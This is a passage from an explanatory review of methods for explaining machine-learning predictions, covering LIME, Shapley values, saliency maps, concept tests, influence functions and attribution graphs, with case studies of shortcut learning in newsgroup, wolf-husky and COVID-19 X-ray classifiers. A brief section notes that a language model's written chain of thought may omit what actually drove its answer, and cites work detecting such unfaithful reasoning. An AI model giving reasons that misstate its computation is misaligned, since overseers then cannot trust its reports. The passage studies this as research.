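The equally weighted fit finds the two words that single deletions miss, but it is still inexact. It is off by 0.175 for every combination, and for the full message it predicts 1.075, which is not a possible probability. The squared errors add up to 0.1225, and the squared differences between the outputs and their average add up to 0.3675. R-squared, the share of the variation that the formula accounts for, is therefore 1 − 0.1225/0.3675 = 2/3. No linear formula can do better on these four cases, because a formula that adds a fixed amount for each word cannot express "either word is enough". Someone who sees a score of 0.35 for "Posting" would expect deleting the word to lower the output, but it would not.

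In the second fit each word scores only 0.14. This fit matches the classifier more closely on the full message but much less closely when both words are missing. As the weight of the last copy approaches zero, so do the scores, which is the same misleading result as deleting one word at a time. A narrow neighbourhood helped Zhang and colleagues find the right features, but here it hides them. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) likewise found that the choice of weights substantially changes how much credit each feature gets for non-linear effects.

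Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may not be faithful if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the formula matches the classifier on the sampled copies and showing the user the result. In the two-word example, an R-squared of 2/3 would be a warning. Describing an input by its parts also limits what an explanation can show. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no list of patches can explain its predictions, since the tone is in all of them.

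### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the credit by a different rule, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. There, the problem is to share out what a group has earned when each member's contribution depends on who else is in the group. For a prediction, the members are the features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. If we add the features in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly those in S come before i. So the Shapley value is the average change in the output when we add feature i.

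The two words in the example can be added in only two orders. Adding "Posting" first raises the output from 0.2 to 0.9, a change of 0.7, and adding it second changes nothing, so its average effect is 0.35. "Host" gets the same value. Deleting a single word from the full message measures only its effect when added last, which is why *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes deleting one part of an input as a Shapley estimate based on a single combination.

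The two words have the same scores as in the equally weighted fit, but the starting point is now 0.2, the output with neither word. The total, 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.35, is exactly 0.9. However, using the same scores to predict the output for a message with just one of the words gives 0.55, while the classifier outputs 0.9. The equally weighted fit was closer for such messages.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give a reason for preferring Shapley values to other scores that add up. They prove that only these scores have three properties together. The scores add up to the model's output for the input in question, and a missing feature gets zero. Also, if the model changes so that a feature's contribution stays the same or rises whatever else is present, its score doesn't fall. They also show that LIME's procedure would give Shapley values if it dropped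 the complexity penalty and used the weights

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where k is the number of features present in the copy and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. The weight is infinite for the full input and for the empty one, and this forces the formula to be exact for both. LIME's usual weights do not force it, so its formula can miss the very prediction it is meant to explain.

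Twenty features give over a million combinations, and Sarpong and Commey consider an exact calculation generally infeasible with more than 20 features. Software usually samples the combinations instead, although a faster exact method exists for models made of decision trees.

Defining what it means for a feature to be absent is harder. For example, "Posting" and "Host" often occur together in a newsgroup header. One option is to replace an absent word with whatever other messages contain, regardless of which words are present. This produces messages with only one of the two header words, which the classifier may rarely have been trained on. The alternative is to average the output over realistic messages that share the words still present. But if a classifier used only "Posting", and "Host" always accompanied it, this second definition would give "Host" half of the credit. According to Sarpong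 and Commey, the two definitions agree only when features are independent, and researchers disagree about which to prefer. For someone looking for a shortcut, the first is safer in this respect, because it never gives credit to a feature that the model doesn't use.

### Gradients and heat maps

LIME and Shapley values can take many runs of the model. If the inside of the model is accessible, a single backward calculation through the network gives the gradient of its output with respect to every pixel:

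∂f_c(x) / ∂xᵢ

Here f_c(x) is the score for class c, and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. A heat map, or saliency map, colours each pixel by the size of this number, showing which pixels would change the score most if their brightness changed very slightly.

That is a different question from which pixels produced the score. Suppose that a network implements the two-word rule as

f = 0.2 + 0.7 · min(1, z₁ + z₂)

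where z₁ and z₂ stand for the two words and may now take values between 0 and 1. With both words fully present, z₁ + z₂ is 2, well above the point where the output stops rising. A slight change to either word has no effect, so both gradients are zero. Researchers call this saturation.

Integrated Gradients, a method from 2017, avoids the problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input b to the actual input:

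IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. If the baseline is a message with neither word, the gradient for each word is 0.7 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. Each word therefore scores 0.35, as it did under Shapley's rule, and the two scores add up to 0.7, the difference between 0.9 and 0.2.

The result depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, f = x₁x₂, when both are 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets half the credit. From (1, 0), the second input gets all of it. Both results are correct, because each explains the change from a different baseline. For images, the usual baseline is all black, so xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for a black pixel, and the pixel scores zero however much the model relies on it. This could be serious for an X-ray of a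 pneumothorax, where the air around the lung appears dark.

Grad-CAM produces coarser maps. In the later layers of many image networks there is a stack of small maps, each of which shows where in the picture the network has detected some pattern. Let A^k be map number k, and let αₖ be the average gradient of the class score over all positions in that map. The value at position (i, j) is

max(0, Σₖ αₖ A^k at (i, j))

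Software then enlarges the result to the size of the picture. The map shows where the network found patterns that raise the score for the class, but not what those patterns are. If it highlights a bird's head, the network may have used the beak, the colour or the texture of the feathers.

### Tests for a concept

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), described in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), can directly test whether stripes matter when a neural network classifies an image as a zebra. The user collects examples of the concept, such as pictures of striped objects, and a set of random pictures. Sets as small as 30 images were enough in some of the paper's experiments. The network processes both sets, and a linear classifier learns to separate them by the network's activity at one layer. The direction v, perpendicular to the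 linear classifier's boundary and pointing toward the striped side, represents the concept.

For a single picture x, the sensitivity of class k to the concept is

S(x) = ∇hₖ(a(x)) · v

where a(x) is the activity at the chosen layer, hₖ turns that activity into the score for class k, and ∇hₖ is the gradient of the score. A positive value means that a small move in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra score for this picture. The TCAV score for the whole class is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive, so it describes the model's treatment of zebras in general.

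Any set of pictures, even a random one, defines a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This guards against meaningless concepts, but a direction can still represent something other than the concept it is named after. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" concept, the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the example pictures of CEOs included suits and ties.

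Concept tests are useful when knowing which part of an image influenced a prediction would not be informative. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that recognises doctors and may rely on whether the person in the picture is a woman. A heat map could highlight the face without showing whether the classifier does this. To run a concept test, the user must first think of the concept and find examples of it.

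### Influential training examples

All of these methods explain a prediction by parts or properties of the input, whereas influence functions rank training examples by how much the prediction depends on each. Koh and Liang used them for this purpose in 2017, and Kim and colleagues describe that work as perturbing data points instead of features.

The direct approach would be to remove one example, train the model again and see what changes. With a million examples, that would take a million training runs. Influence functions estimate the answer from the model that already exists. If ℓ is the penalty for an error and n is the number of training examples, then removing example z changes the penalty on a test case t by approximately

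(1/n) · ∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The gradients ∇ℓ are taken with respect to the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers. The ᵀ turns the first gradient from a column into a row so that the product is a single number. H is a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training penalty curves around the trained parameters. If the result is positive, removing z would increase the error on t, so z helped the model with this case.

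The formula is an approximation. Suppose that a model predicts the same number for everything, that the penalty is half the squared error, and that the training labels are 1, 2 and 6. Training sets that number to the average, 3. Without the 6 it would be 1.5, a drop of 1.5. The formula estimates the change as (1/n) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z), which is (3 − 6)/3, a drop of 1. With a thousand examples, the estimate for such a model would be within about 0.1% of the true change. For a neural network with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, so software has to approximate H too.

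For a horse picture with a source tag, the most influential examples might be other tagged pictures. A person would still have to notice what they have in common, since the ranking only lists the examples and doesn't show why they were influential.

### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit changes one aspect of the input to see whether the prediction changes. If x̃ is the edited input, the effect is f(x) − f(x̃). Pasting the source tag onto the Ferrari was a counterfactual edit. An edit shows the model's actual response to the change, which a linear formula only approximates. It also needs no list of features, so a user can lighten an X-ray or change a patient's sex in a written case.

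Some programs search for the edit themselves, looking for the x̃ that is as close as possible to x while giving a different prediction:

minimise d(x, x̃) subject to class(x̃) ≠ class(x)

where d is a measure of distance. If only deletions are allowed, the answer in the two-word example is to delete both "Posting" and "Host". This tells the user what would have to change, which a pair of equal scores does not.

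An edit can change more than intended. Covering part of a photograph with a grey rectangle removes what was there but also adds a rectangle, and the model may respond to that. One of the remedies Sarpong and Commey describe is to fill the gap with plausible content from an image generator, but the result then depends on the generator as well as the classifier.

### Reasons that a language model writes

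Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the preceding text as input. They can also explain their answers in ordinary sentences. If a user asks for reasons after the model has answered, the model generates them from the question and the answer, so they cannot have influenced that answer. A model can also write its reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought. It then generates the answer from both the question and the reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the answer. Developers now train many models to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

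Written reasons are more flexible than scores. A sentence such as "either header word would have been enough" describes the two-word rule exactly, which no linear formula could do. But the model generates the sentence like any other text. No step measures the computation that led to the answer or compares it with the reasons. Even a chain of thought that precedes the answer may leave out something that affected it.

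### Internal features and attribution graphs

Other researchers look inside the language model. At each layer, the model represents a token by a long list of numbers, h. Single numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers train a second, much smaller network called a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the list in more readable terms. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, give its equations:

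a = ψ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first line turns h into a longer list, a, whose entries are the features. The second computes ĥ, an approximation of h, from those features. The W's and b's are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and ψ is a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. As a result, each feature tends to become active on texts that share a recognisable theme.

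The features come without names. Jiang and colleagues follow a common labelling method, in which another language model generates a label such as "mentions of dogs" from ten phrases that activate a feature and ten that don't. They used an existing autoencoder for one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. The autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which 61,521 have labels. The researchers had some of the labels rewritten because they were poor. They used the features to analyse collections of text. Explaining an output takes more than listing the active features, because a feature can be active without affecting what the model outputs next.

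Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a way of tracing these effects in 2025, and later work has adapted it. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how the parts of one prompt contributed to one output token. It requires a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the activity at some point in a model, whereas a transcoder learns to imitate what one of the model's components does with its input. Here, those components are the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks of ordinary neurons in every layer. In one version, the cross-layer transcoder, a layer's features can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and all later ones.

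The researchers put the transcoders in place of the MLPs and run the prompt through this replacement model. They then hold some of its calculations fixed at the values they had on this prompt, including the attention patterns, which control how much information each token takes from the others. With those fixed, the replacement model is linear around the prompt, so each contribution can be calculated separately. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, who apply the method to image models, compute the contribution of a source feature s to a later feature t as

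A(s→t) = aₛ · ∂aₜ/∂aₛ

where aₛ and aₜ are the activities of the two features. In their graph for a picture of a school bus, features for colours and textures such as "blue" and "grid" lead to features for wheels and windows, and these lead to "working vehicle" and "school bus".

The two-word rule shows what such a graph can add to a gradient. Suppose a network computes it with two internal features. Feature P counts how many of the words are present, and feature Q is 1 only if both are. The output is

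0.2 + 0.7P − 0.7Q

With both words present, P is 2 and Q is 1, so P contributes 1.4 to the output and Q contributes −0.7, and the total is 0.9. Each word supports both features, so its overall gradient is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 and a heat map would leave it blank. The graph shows the paths through P and Q separately, so a reader can see that the words matter and that Q cancels the effect of the second word.

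Real graphs are too large to read in full, so researchers prune them. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the output, and then the connections that account for 95% of the connections' total effect. The replacement model is also imperfect, so the graphs in *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to an image generator, include error nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. If much of the effect passes through these nodes, much of the output is unexplained. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to one token and not another.

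People still do much of the interpretation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph. Anyone can now compute graphs for some models with the open-source program circuit-tracer, or view them on the website Neuronpedia, but a reader usually has to group related features and name each group. A wrong name can mislead a reader even if every number in the graph is right. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the work of grouping and naming.

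Written reasons and attribution graphs can also be used together. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) looks for places where a model's written reasoning doesn't match its internal computation. It picks out tokens in the reasoning and traces the internal features that led to them, which gives a small graph for each sentence.

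## Experiments and cases in which explanations exposed a bad model

Judging models by their explanations became popular largely because it worked in a few memorable cases. Two come from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. Another comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers examined programs that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays.

### Choosing between two newsgroup classifiers

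The header word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the newsgroup classifier's training messages, nearly all of them from the atheism class. If the two classes were equally large, a rule that predicted "atheism" whenever the word was present and "Christianity" otherwise would be right about 72% of the time. On web pages without newsgroup headers, the same rule would always predict "Christianity" and be right half the time.

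LIME's explanations listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the words behind the classifier's predictions, and even someone with no knowledge of machine learning can see that these have nothing to do with religion. Removing the headers did not fully solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second classifier on the messages after removing many of the features that would not carry over to other texts. They tested both classifiers on held-out messages and on the 1,638 web pages about the same subjects.

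| Classifier | Held-out messages | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer choosing by held-out accuracy would pick the original classifier, which does 11.7 points worse on the web pages.

The researchers then tested whether people who were not experts in machine learning could choose the better classifier. They recruited workers who knew something about religion from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw six messages with explanations of both classifiers' predictions side by side. Each explanation contained at most six words. The researchers randomised the position of the classifiers and the order of the messages. Each worker then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world and gave a reason.

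There were four versions of the task, each with 100 workers. The explanations came either from LIME or from the greedy method, which removes influential words one at a time. The six messages were either random or selected by a procedure called submodular pick, which looks for a small set of explanations that together cover the words the model relies on most. If Wᵢⱼ is the size of word j's score in the explanation of message i, the importance of the word is

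Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

The coverage of a set of messages is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. The procedure starts with the message that has the highest coverage, then repeatedly adds the one that raises coverage most. Suppose "Posting" has an importance of 3, "Host" 2 and "God" 1. Once a message explained by "Posting" and "Host" has been chosen, another explained by "Posting" adds no coverage, but one explained by "God" adds 1, so the procedure chooses that one next. This method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

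Workers did well in all four versions. They chose correctly more often with submodular pick than with randomly chosen messages, and more often with LIME than with the greedy method. A few were confused and chose for arbitrary reasons, but most said they chose one classifier because it clearly used more meaningful words.

Every worker saw explanations, however, so the experiment cannot show how many would have chosen correctly from the messages and predictions alone. Some indirect evidence suggests this would have been hard. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on this collection without noticing its serious problems, and they add that many researchers had published classifiers for the task that would not generalise. But participants in the earlier study did not choose between these two classifiers, and comparing two models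 is easier than noticing a fault in one.

The experiment also used only one pair of classifiers, and the one with the more sensible words was the better one. Someone who always prefers the classifier that uses familiar religious words would choose correctly without being able to judge models in general. To distinguish that preference from real judgment, the researchers would have needed a second pair in which the classifier with the more sensible words did worse on new pages. The better classifier also isn't necessarily good enough to use, since the cleaned one was still wrong on 31% of the pages.

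A simulation in the same paper covered many more pairs of models. The researchers added ten artificial words to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% of those in the other. With classes of equal size, a review containing the word therefore had a two-thirds chance of belonging to the class where it was more common. In the test data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews in both classes, so it didn't help predict the class. They then trained pairs of random forests until they had two whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%.

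A simulated reader marked any artificial word it saw in the explanations as untrustworthy and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on the marked words. Over 800 runs, it chose correctly more often with LIME than with the greedy method, and submodular pick helped most when the reader saw only a few explanations. The Parzen method had come close to LIME for judging single predictions, but here its explanations led to choices only slightly better than guessing. The number of runs rules out a lucky pair of classifiers as the reason for LIME's success, but this simulated reader, like the earlier one, recognised every bad feature it was shown.

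In a further experiment, workers removed words they considered irrelevant and improved the original classifier.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known example in the 2016 paper is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it badly, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. So the researchers knew what the classifier was doing before they explained any of its predictions.

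The researchers showed 27 people with a background in machine learning ten predictions from a classifier meant to distinguish wolves from huskies. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a wolf without snow, which the classifier labeled a husky, and a husky on snow, which it labeled a wolf. The participants said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with explanations, which for the misclassified husky showed patches of snow, and answered the questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each person had mentioned snow or the background.

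| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment's main weakness is that it had no control group, so it is uncertain how much of the change in trust the explanations caused. The participants looked at the photographs a second time and answered the same questions again, which may have made some of them suspicious or given them time to work out what was wrong. A group that saw the same photographs twice without explanations would have shown how much of the change came from the second look. The small sample is a lesser concern. If seven people moved from trust to distrust and nobody moved the other way, a result that one-sided would occur only once in 64 tries if each person were equally likely to move in either direction.

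The experiment also had no sound classifier for comparison. If explanations make people distrust every model, they will lower trust in a bad one too, and the result will look like a success. Let T stand for the share of people who trust a model. What matters is whether explanations widen the gap between sound and bad models:

[T(sound, explained) − T(bad, explained)] − [T(sound, unexplained) − T(bad, unexplained)]

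Ribeiro and colleagues measured trust only in the bad model, which 10 of 27 participants trusted before seeing explanations and 3 of 27 trusted afterward. Explanations therefore increased distrust where it was warranted, but the experiment did not show that distrust would have stayed low for a good model.

Nearly half the participants had named the snow before seeing any explanations. The two mistakes were a strong hint, since each broke the usual link between animal and background, much like a counterfactual edit. These participants had also mentioned other possible patterns and were much more certain about the snow afterwards, so for them the explanations confirmed a suspicion. The 13 or more people who named the snow only after seeing explanations are better evidence that an explanation can reveal something new, although they too had seen the two mistakes.

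Participants who distrusted the classifier had not always recognised its fault, and recognising the fault did not always lead to distrust. Of the 27 participants, 17 distrusted the classifier at the start but only 12 named the snow, so at least five distrusted it without having identified the fault. At the end, 25 named the snow and three still trusted the classifier, so at least one person named the snow and trusted the classifier anyway. The paper doesn't report why, but someone might reasonably expect most wolves to appear in snow.

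### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

The fault in the next case was unintentional. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when laboratory tests were scarce in some places, several groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt networks of this kind to find out what they had learned.

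They had reason to be suspicious from the start, because the earlier groups had typically taken their COVID-19 cases from one source and their other X-rays from another. To reproduce this, DeGrave and colleagues took the positive cases from a public collection of 408 X-rays, gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites. The negative cases came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, a hospital Zech and colleagues had also used. Any consistent difference between the sources would therefore match the diagnosis perfectly. A program that recognised only the source could rank every positive X-ray above every negative one, which would give it an AUC of 1.

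A second dataset was meant to be fairer. The same research team had published both its positive and its negative X-rays, all from the region of Valencia in Spain. But the 96,270 negative X-rays came from a single hospital, while the 1,596 positive ones came from several hospitals and a different period.

The networks performed well on held-out X-rays from the dataset they had trained on. Networks trained on the first dataset lost half their predictive performance when the researchers tested them on the Spanish one. To the researchers' surprise, networks trained on the Spanish dataset also did well on held-out X-rays from that dataset and poorly on the first, so using X-rays from a common region had not removed the problem.

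The drop could have had causes other than shortcuts. The networks might have been too complex for the task, but simpler models had the same problem. The two datasets might also have defined a positive case differently. Doctors who publish an X-ray in a paper probably choose one with visible signs of disease. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish X-rays, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, which left shortcuts as the best explanation.

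Up to this point, the evidence came from accuracy alone. To find out which shortcuts the networks used, the researchers computed heat maps with Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients. Instead of a single black baseline, it averages over many baselines b, in this case COVID-negative X-rays from the training data:

φᵢ = average over b and α of (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ

The scores show why the model's output for this X-ray differs from its output for typical negative ones. With these baselines, a black pixel no longer automatically gets a score of zero.

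Some heat maps highlighted the lungs, as they should. But the maps also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters or tokens that show the side of the body, whose style differed between the sources. In X-rays taken from publications, they highlighted arrows and other annotations. They also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19. The researchers attributed this highlighting to differences in how patients were positioned and in whether the X-ray beam passed through the body from front to back or back to front.

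A second method generated altered X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues trained one network, G, to make a negative X-ray look positive, and another, F, to do the reverse. They trained two more networks to tell the altered images from real ones, which pushed G and F to produce convincing images. Training also penalised the difference between x and F(G(x)), so that an image converted and then converted back would closely match the original. This discouraged changes unrelated to the difference between negative and positive X-rays.

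To make an X-ray look positive, the network made both lungs more opaque, as COVID-19 pneumonia often does. It also frequently added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and it altered the image borders. These changes show how the two groups of X-rays differ, but not which differences the COVID-19 detectors used. When the researchers gave the altered images to the detectors, the predictions reliably switched to the other class, so the alterations must have included most of what the detectors relied on. But each altered image could contain changes to both the lungs and the markers, so this test doesn't show how much each contributed.

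The researchers edited X-rays by hand to test how particular features affected the model's predictions. They took a positive and a negative X-ray and swapped only their laterality markers. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative X-ray (a rise of 13.85 in the log odds) and divided them by about 280 for the positive one (a fall of 5.63). As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had as large an effect on the positive X-ray, and only four did on the negative one. When they moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to be in positive X-rays, the predicted odds rose about 700-fold.

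These figures come from particular images, and even a million-fold increase in the odds need not change the diagnosis if the odds were tiny to begin with. But the detectors responded strongly to a marker that gives a doctor no information about the patient's lungs. This is stronger evidence than the heat maps because only the marker was changed.

### Shortcuts that survive at a new hospital

The drop in performance on the other dataset had already shown that something was wrong. DeGrave and colleagues argue that such a test isn't enough, because some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. If a model is right for a good reason on a share g of the cases, because of local shortcuts on a share b₁, and because of shortcuts that also work elsewhere on a share b₂, its internal accuracy is g + b₁ + b₂. At a new hospital its accuracy is roughly g + b₂, and the test can't separate g from b₂.

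For example, if men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both datasets, a network could gain accuracy on both by working out the patient's sex from the X-ray. Networks trained on one dataset to recognise sex, or the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, also did well on the other. The difference in patient positioning that the detectors relied on was present in both datasets.

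The researchers conclude from this that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. That may be true, but they measured only the half of the performance that was lost. They showed that shortcuts could contribute to the remaining half, but did not measure how much.

Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) later found suspicious cues in a model whose performance had held up at a new hospital. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, they retrained ten published types of model on 20,515 X-ray examinations from 25 British hospitals. Many of the original publications had reported AUCs above 0.90. After retraining, the best model scored 0.75 on held-out British X-rays, 0.78 at a hospital trust in Leeds that had contributed no training data, and 0.71 at a hospital in Spain. The Leeds result alone would have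 given a developer no reason to suspect a shortcut.

The researchers made heat maps for X-rays from Leeds that the model had correctly classified as COVID-19. Grad-CAM consistently highlighted relevant parts of the lungs, often the lower areas, and the edges of the heart. A finer-grained gradient method highlighted similar areas, but also heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. Very ill patients in any hospital may have such equipment, so a model could use it as a sign of COVID-19 both in Leeds and in the hospitals that supplied its training data.

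The edges of the heart suggested a less obvious shortcut, the direction of the X-ray. Hospitals often take X-rays from front to back when a patient is too ill to get into the usual position, and this changes how the heart looks. In the training data, 83% of the positive X-rays were front-to-back, compared with 65% of the negative ones. The best model also gave more false alarms on front-to-back X-rays. But the direction can't account for most of the model's performance, because a program that used only the direction would have an AUC of (1 + 0.83 − 0.65)/2, or 0.59, by the formula used earlier for the two hospitals.

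To test whether the models relied on cues outside the lungs, Harkness and colleagues retrained the three best ones on X-rays cropped to the lung area. This removed most annotations but left much of the equipment in view. Performance in Leeds fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.77 for the best model. The researchers suggest that the cropped models had lost access to shortcuts. But such a small drop could also mean that the annotations had never mattered much, or that the retrained model used the remaining equipment instead. Without edits like the marker swaps, the heat maps can reveal suspicious cues but not how much the model depended on those cues.

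### When the heat map looks right

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that hospitals should require explanations before using such models. Others have since used explanations to argue that a model is sound. Okada, Umemura and colleagues (2024), in *"KAIZEN" method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis*, cite the warning about external tests as their reason for making heat maps. They developed two models for CT scans, which image the chest in thin slices, using 2,400,200 slices from 5,156 patients at 12 Japanese emergency centres. The model that judged whole scans had an AUC of 0.953 on 406 test patients.

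The study's heat maps highlighted hazy patches and nodules in the lungs, which are plausible signs of COVID-19. The researchers inferred that the models were unlikely to have learned the characteristics of particular hospitals or scanners. But a scanner can affect the texture of the whole image, including the lungs, so a highlighted patch of lung doesn't show whether the model used signs of disease or the scanner's texture. The researchers acknowledge that they judged the maps only by eye, and they don't report editing the images to check their interpretation.

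The way they collected their data is better evidence for the model than the heat maps are. The 12 centres supplied scans of COVID-19, other lung diseases and healthy lungs, and every test patient had arrived with fever or breathing failure and was suspected of having COVID-19. The model therefore had to distinguish COVID-19 from conditions that resemble it, which the earlier X-ray networks had mostly not had to do.

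### Conditions that made the faults easy to find

An explanation can easily show a header word, a patch of snow or a letter on an X-ray, because each is a separate part of the input that LIME can list or a heat map can highlight. People could also recognise these as irrelevant without studying the model. The position of a patient's shoulders was harder to recognise as suspicious, because that required knowing how radiologists read X-rays. In the asthma case, even a doctor would have needed to know how hospitals had treated the earlier patients.

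The investigators usually had a good idea of what to look for. Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately chosen wolf pictures with snow in them. DeGrave and colleagues already knew that the source of an X-ray revealed the diagnosis and that pneumonia detectors could learn from text on the image. The photographer's tag on the horse pictures was an exception, because nobody had suspected it.

The researchers in these cases could also check the explanations. The 60 extra photographs confirmed that the classifier responded to snow, and swapping the markers confirmed that the COVID-19 detectors responded to them. For the newsgroup classifier, the web pages showed that something was wrong, and retraining without many of the suspect features raised accuracy on those pages by 11.7 points. A doctor who sees a heat map beside a diagnosis usually has no such check and must trust that the map is faithful.

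## Does the explanation describe what the model did?

Premise 1 requires an explanation to be faithful, but a reader who looks at the explanation can judge only whether it is plausible.

A pneumonia detector might rely mostly on the metal token in the corner of the X-ray while its heat map highlights a hazy patch of lung. A radiologist sees what looks like a good reason and approves the detector, which then fails at a hospital that uses different tokens. Her trust was unwarranted, because the map would have looked just as good if the detector could not recognise pneumonia at all. If the detector instead relies on the lungs but its map highlights the token, the radiologist may reject a useful tool. Adebayo and colleagues found such false alarms in their 2022 study.

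Faithful explanations can also look wrong. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which can help a model although they have no statistical link to what it predicts. For example, let the brightness of a patch of lung be d + e, where d comes from the disease and e from the exposure of the whole picture, and let the brightness of an empty corner be e. A model can isolate the disease by subtracting one from the other:

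(d + e) − e = d

There is a good reason for the model to use the corner, even though it has nothing to do with the disease. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, LIME, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations can all give importance to such variables.

How much a plausible explanation should raise someone's trust depends on how often faulty models get plausible explanations too. By Bayes' rule,

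odds(sound, given a plausible explanation) = odds(sound) · P(plausible | sound) / P(plausible | faulty)

Suppose that half of all models are sound and 90% of sound models get plausible explanations. A plausible explanation then raises the odds that a model is sound from 1:1 to 9:1 if 10% of faulty models also get one, but only to 9:8 if 80% do. A model's builder can also deliberately make its explanations misleading, according to research that *Metabolic Saliency as KL-Divergence Estimator* cites.

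### Recovering features that researchers already know

One way to test faithfulness is to explain a model whose important features are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on the book and DVD reviews so that each model used at most ten features for any one review. They therefore knew which words each prediction depended on, and LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of those words on average. But people can read models this simple without LIME, and this success rate may not hold for a network with millions of parameters.

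*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of larger models on recordings in which the time of each sound was known. One network detected the word "little" in speech, and another counted the kicks in a sequence of drum sounds. The researchers masked random stretches of each recording and fitted three kinds of simple model to the network's outputs: a linear formula like LIME's, a version of Shapley values, and a random forest. They then checked whether the segments containing the sound got higher importance scores than the rest. All three methods did much better than chance, and for the word "little" they were almost perfect. The random forest did best on every task, which suggests that linear formulas miss interactions between segments, as LIME's formula did with "Posting" and "Host".

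The location of a sound is only a proxy for what the network used. If a network relied on a hum in the background, an explanation that highlighted the hum would be faithful but get a low score. Bolaños and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing simple tasks and explaining only correct predictions. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about models that rely on shortcuts, which are the models people most need explanations for.

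### Randomising the network

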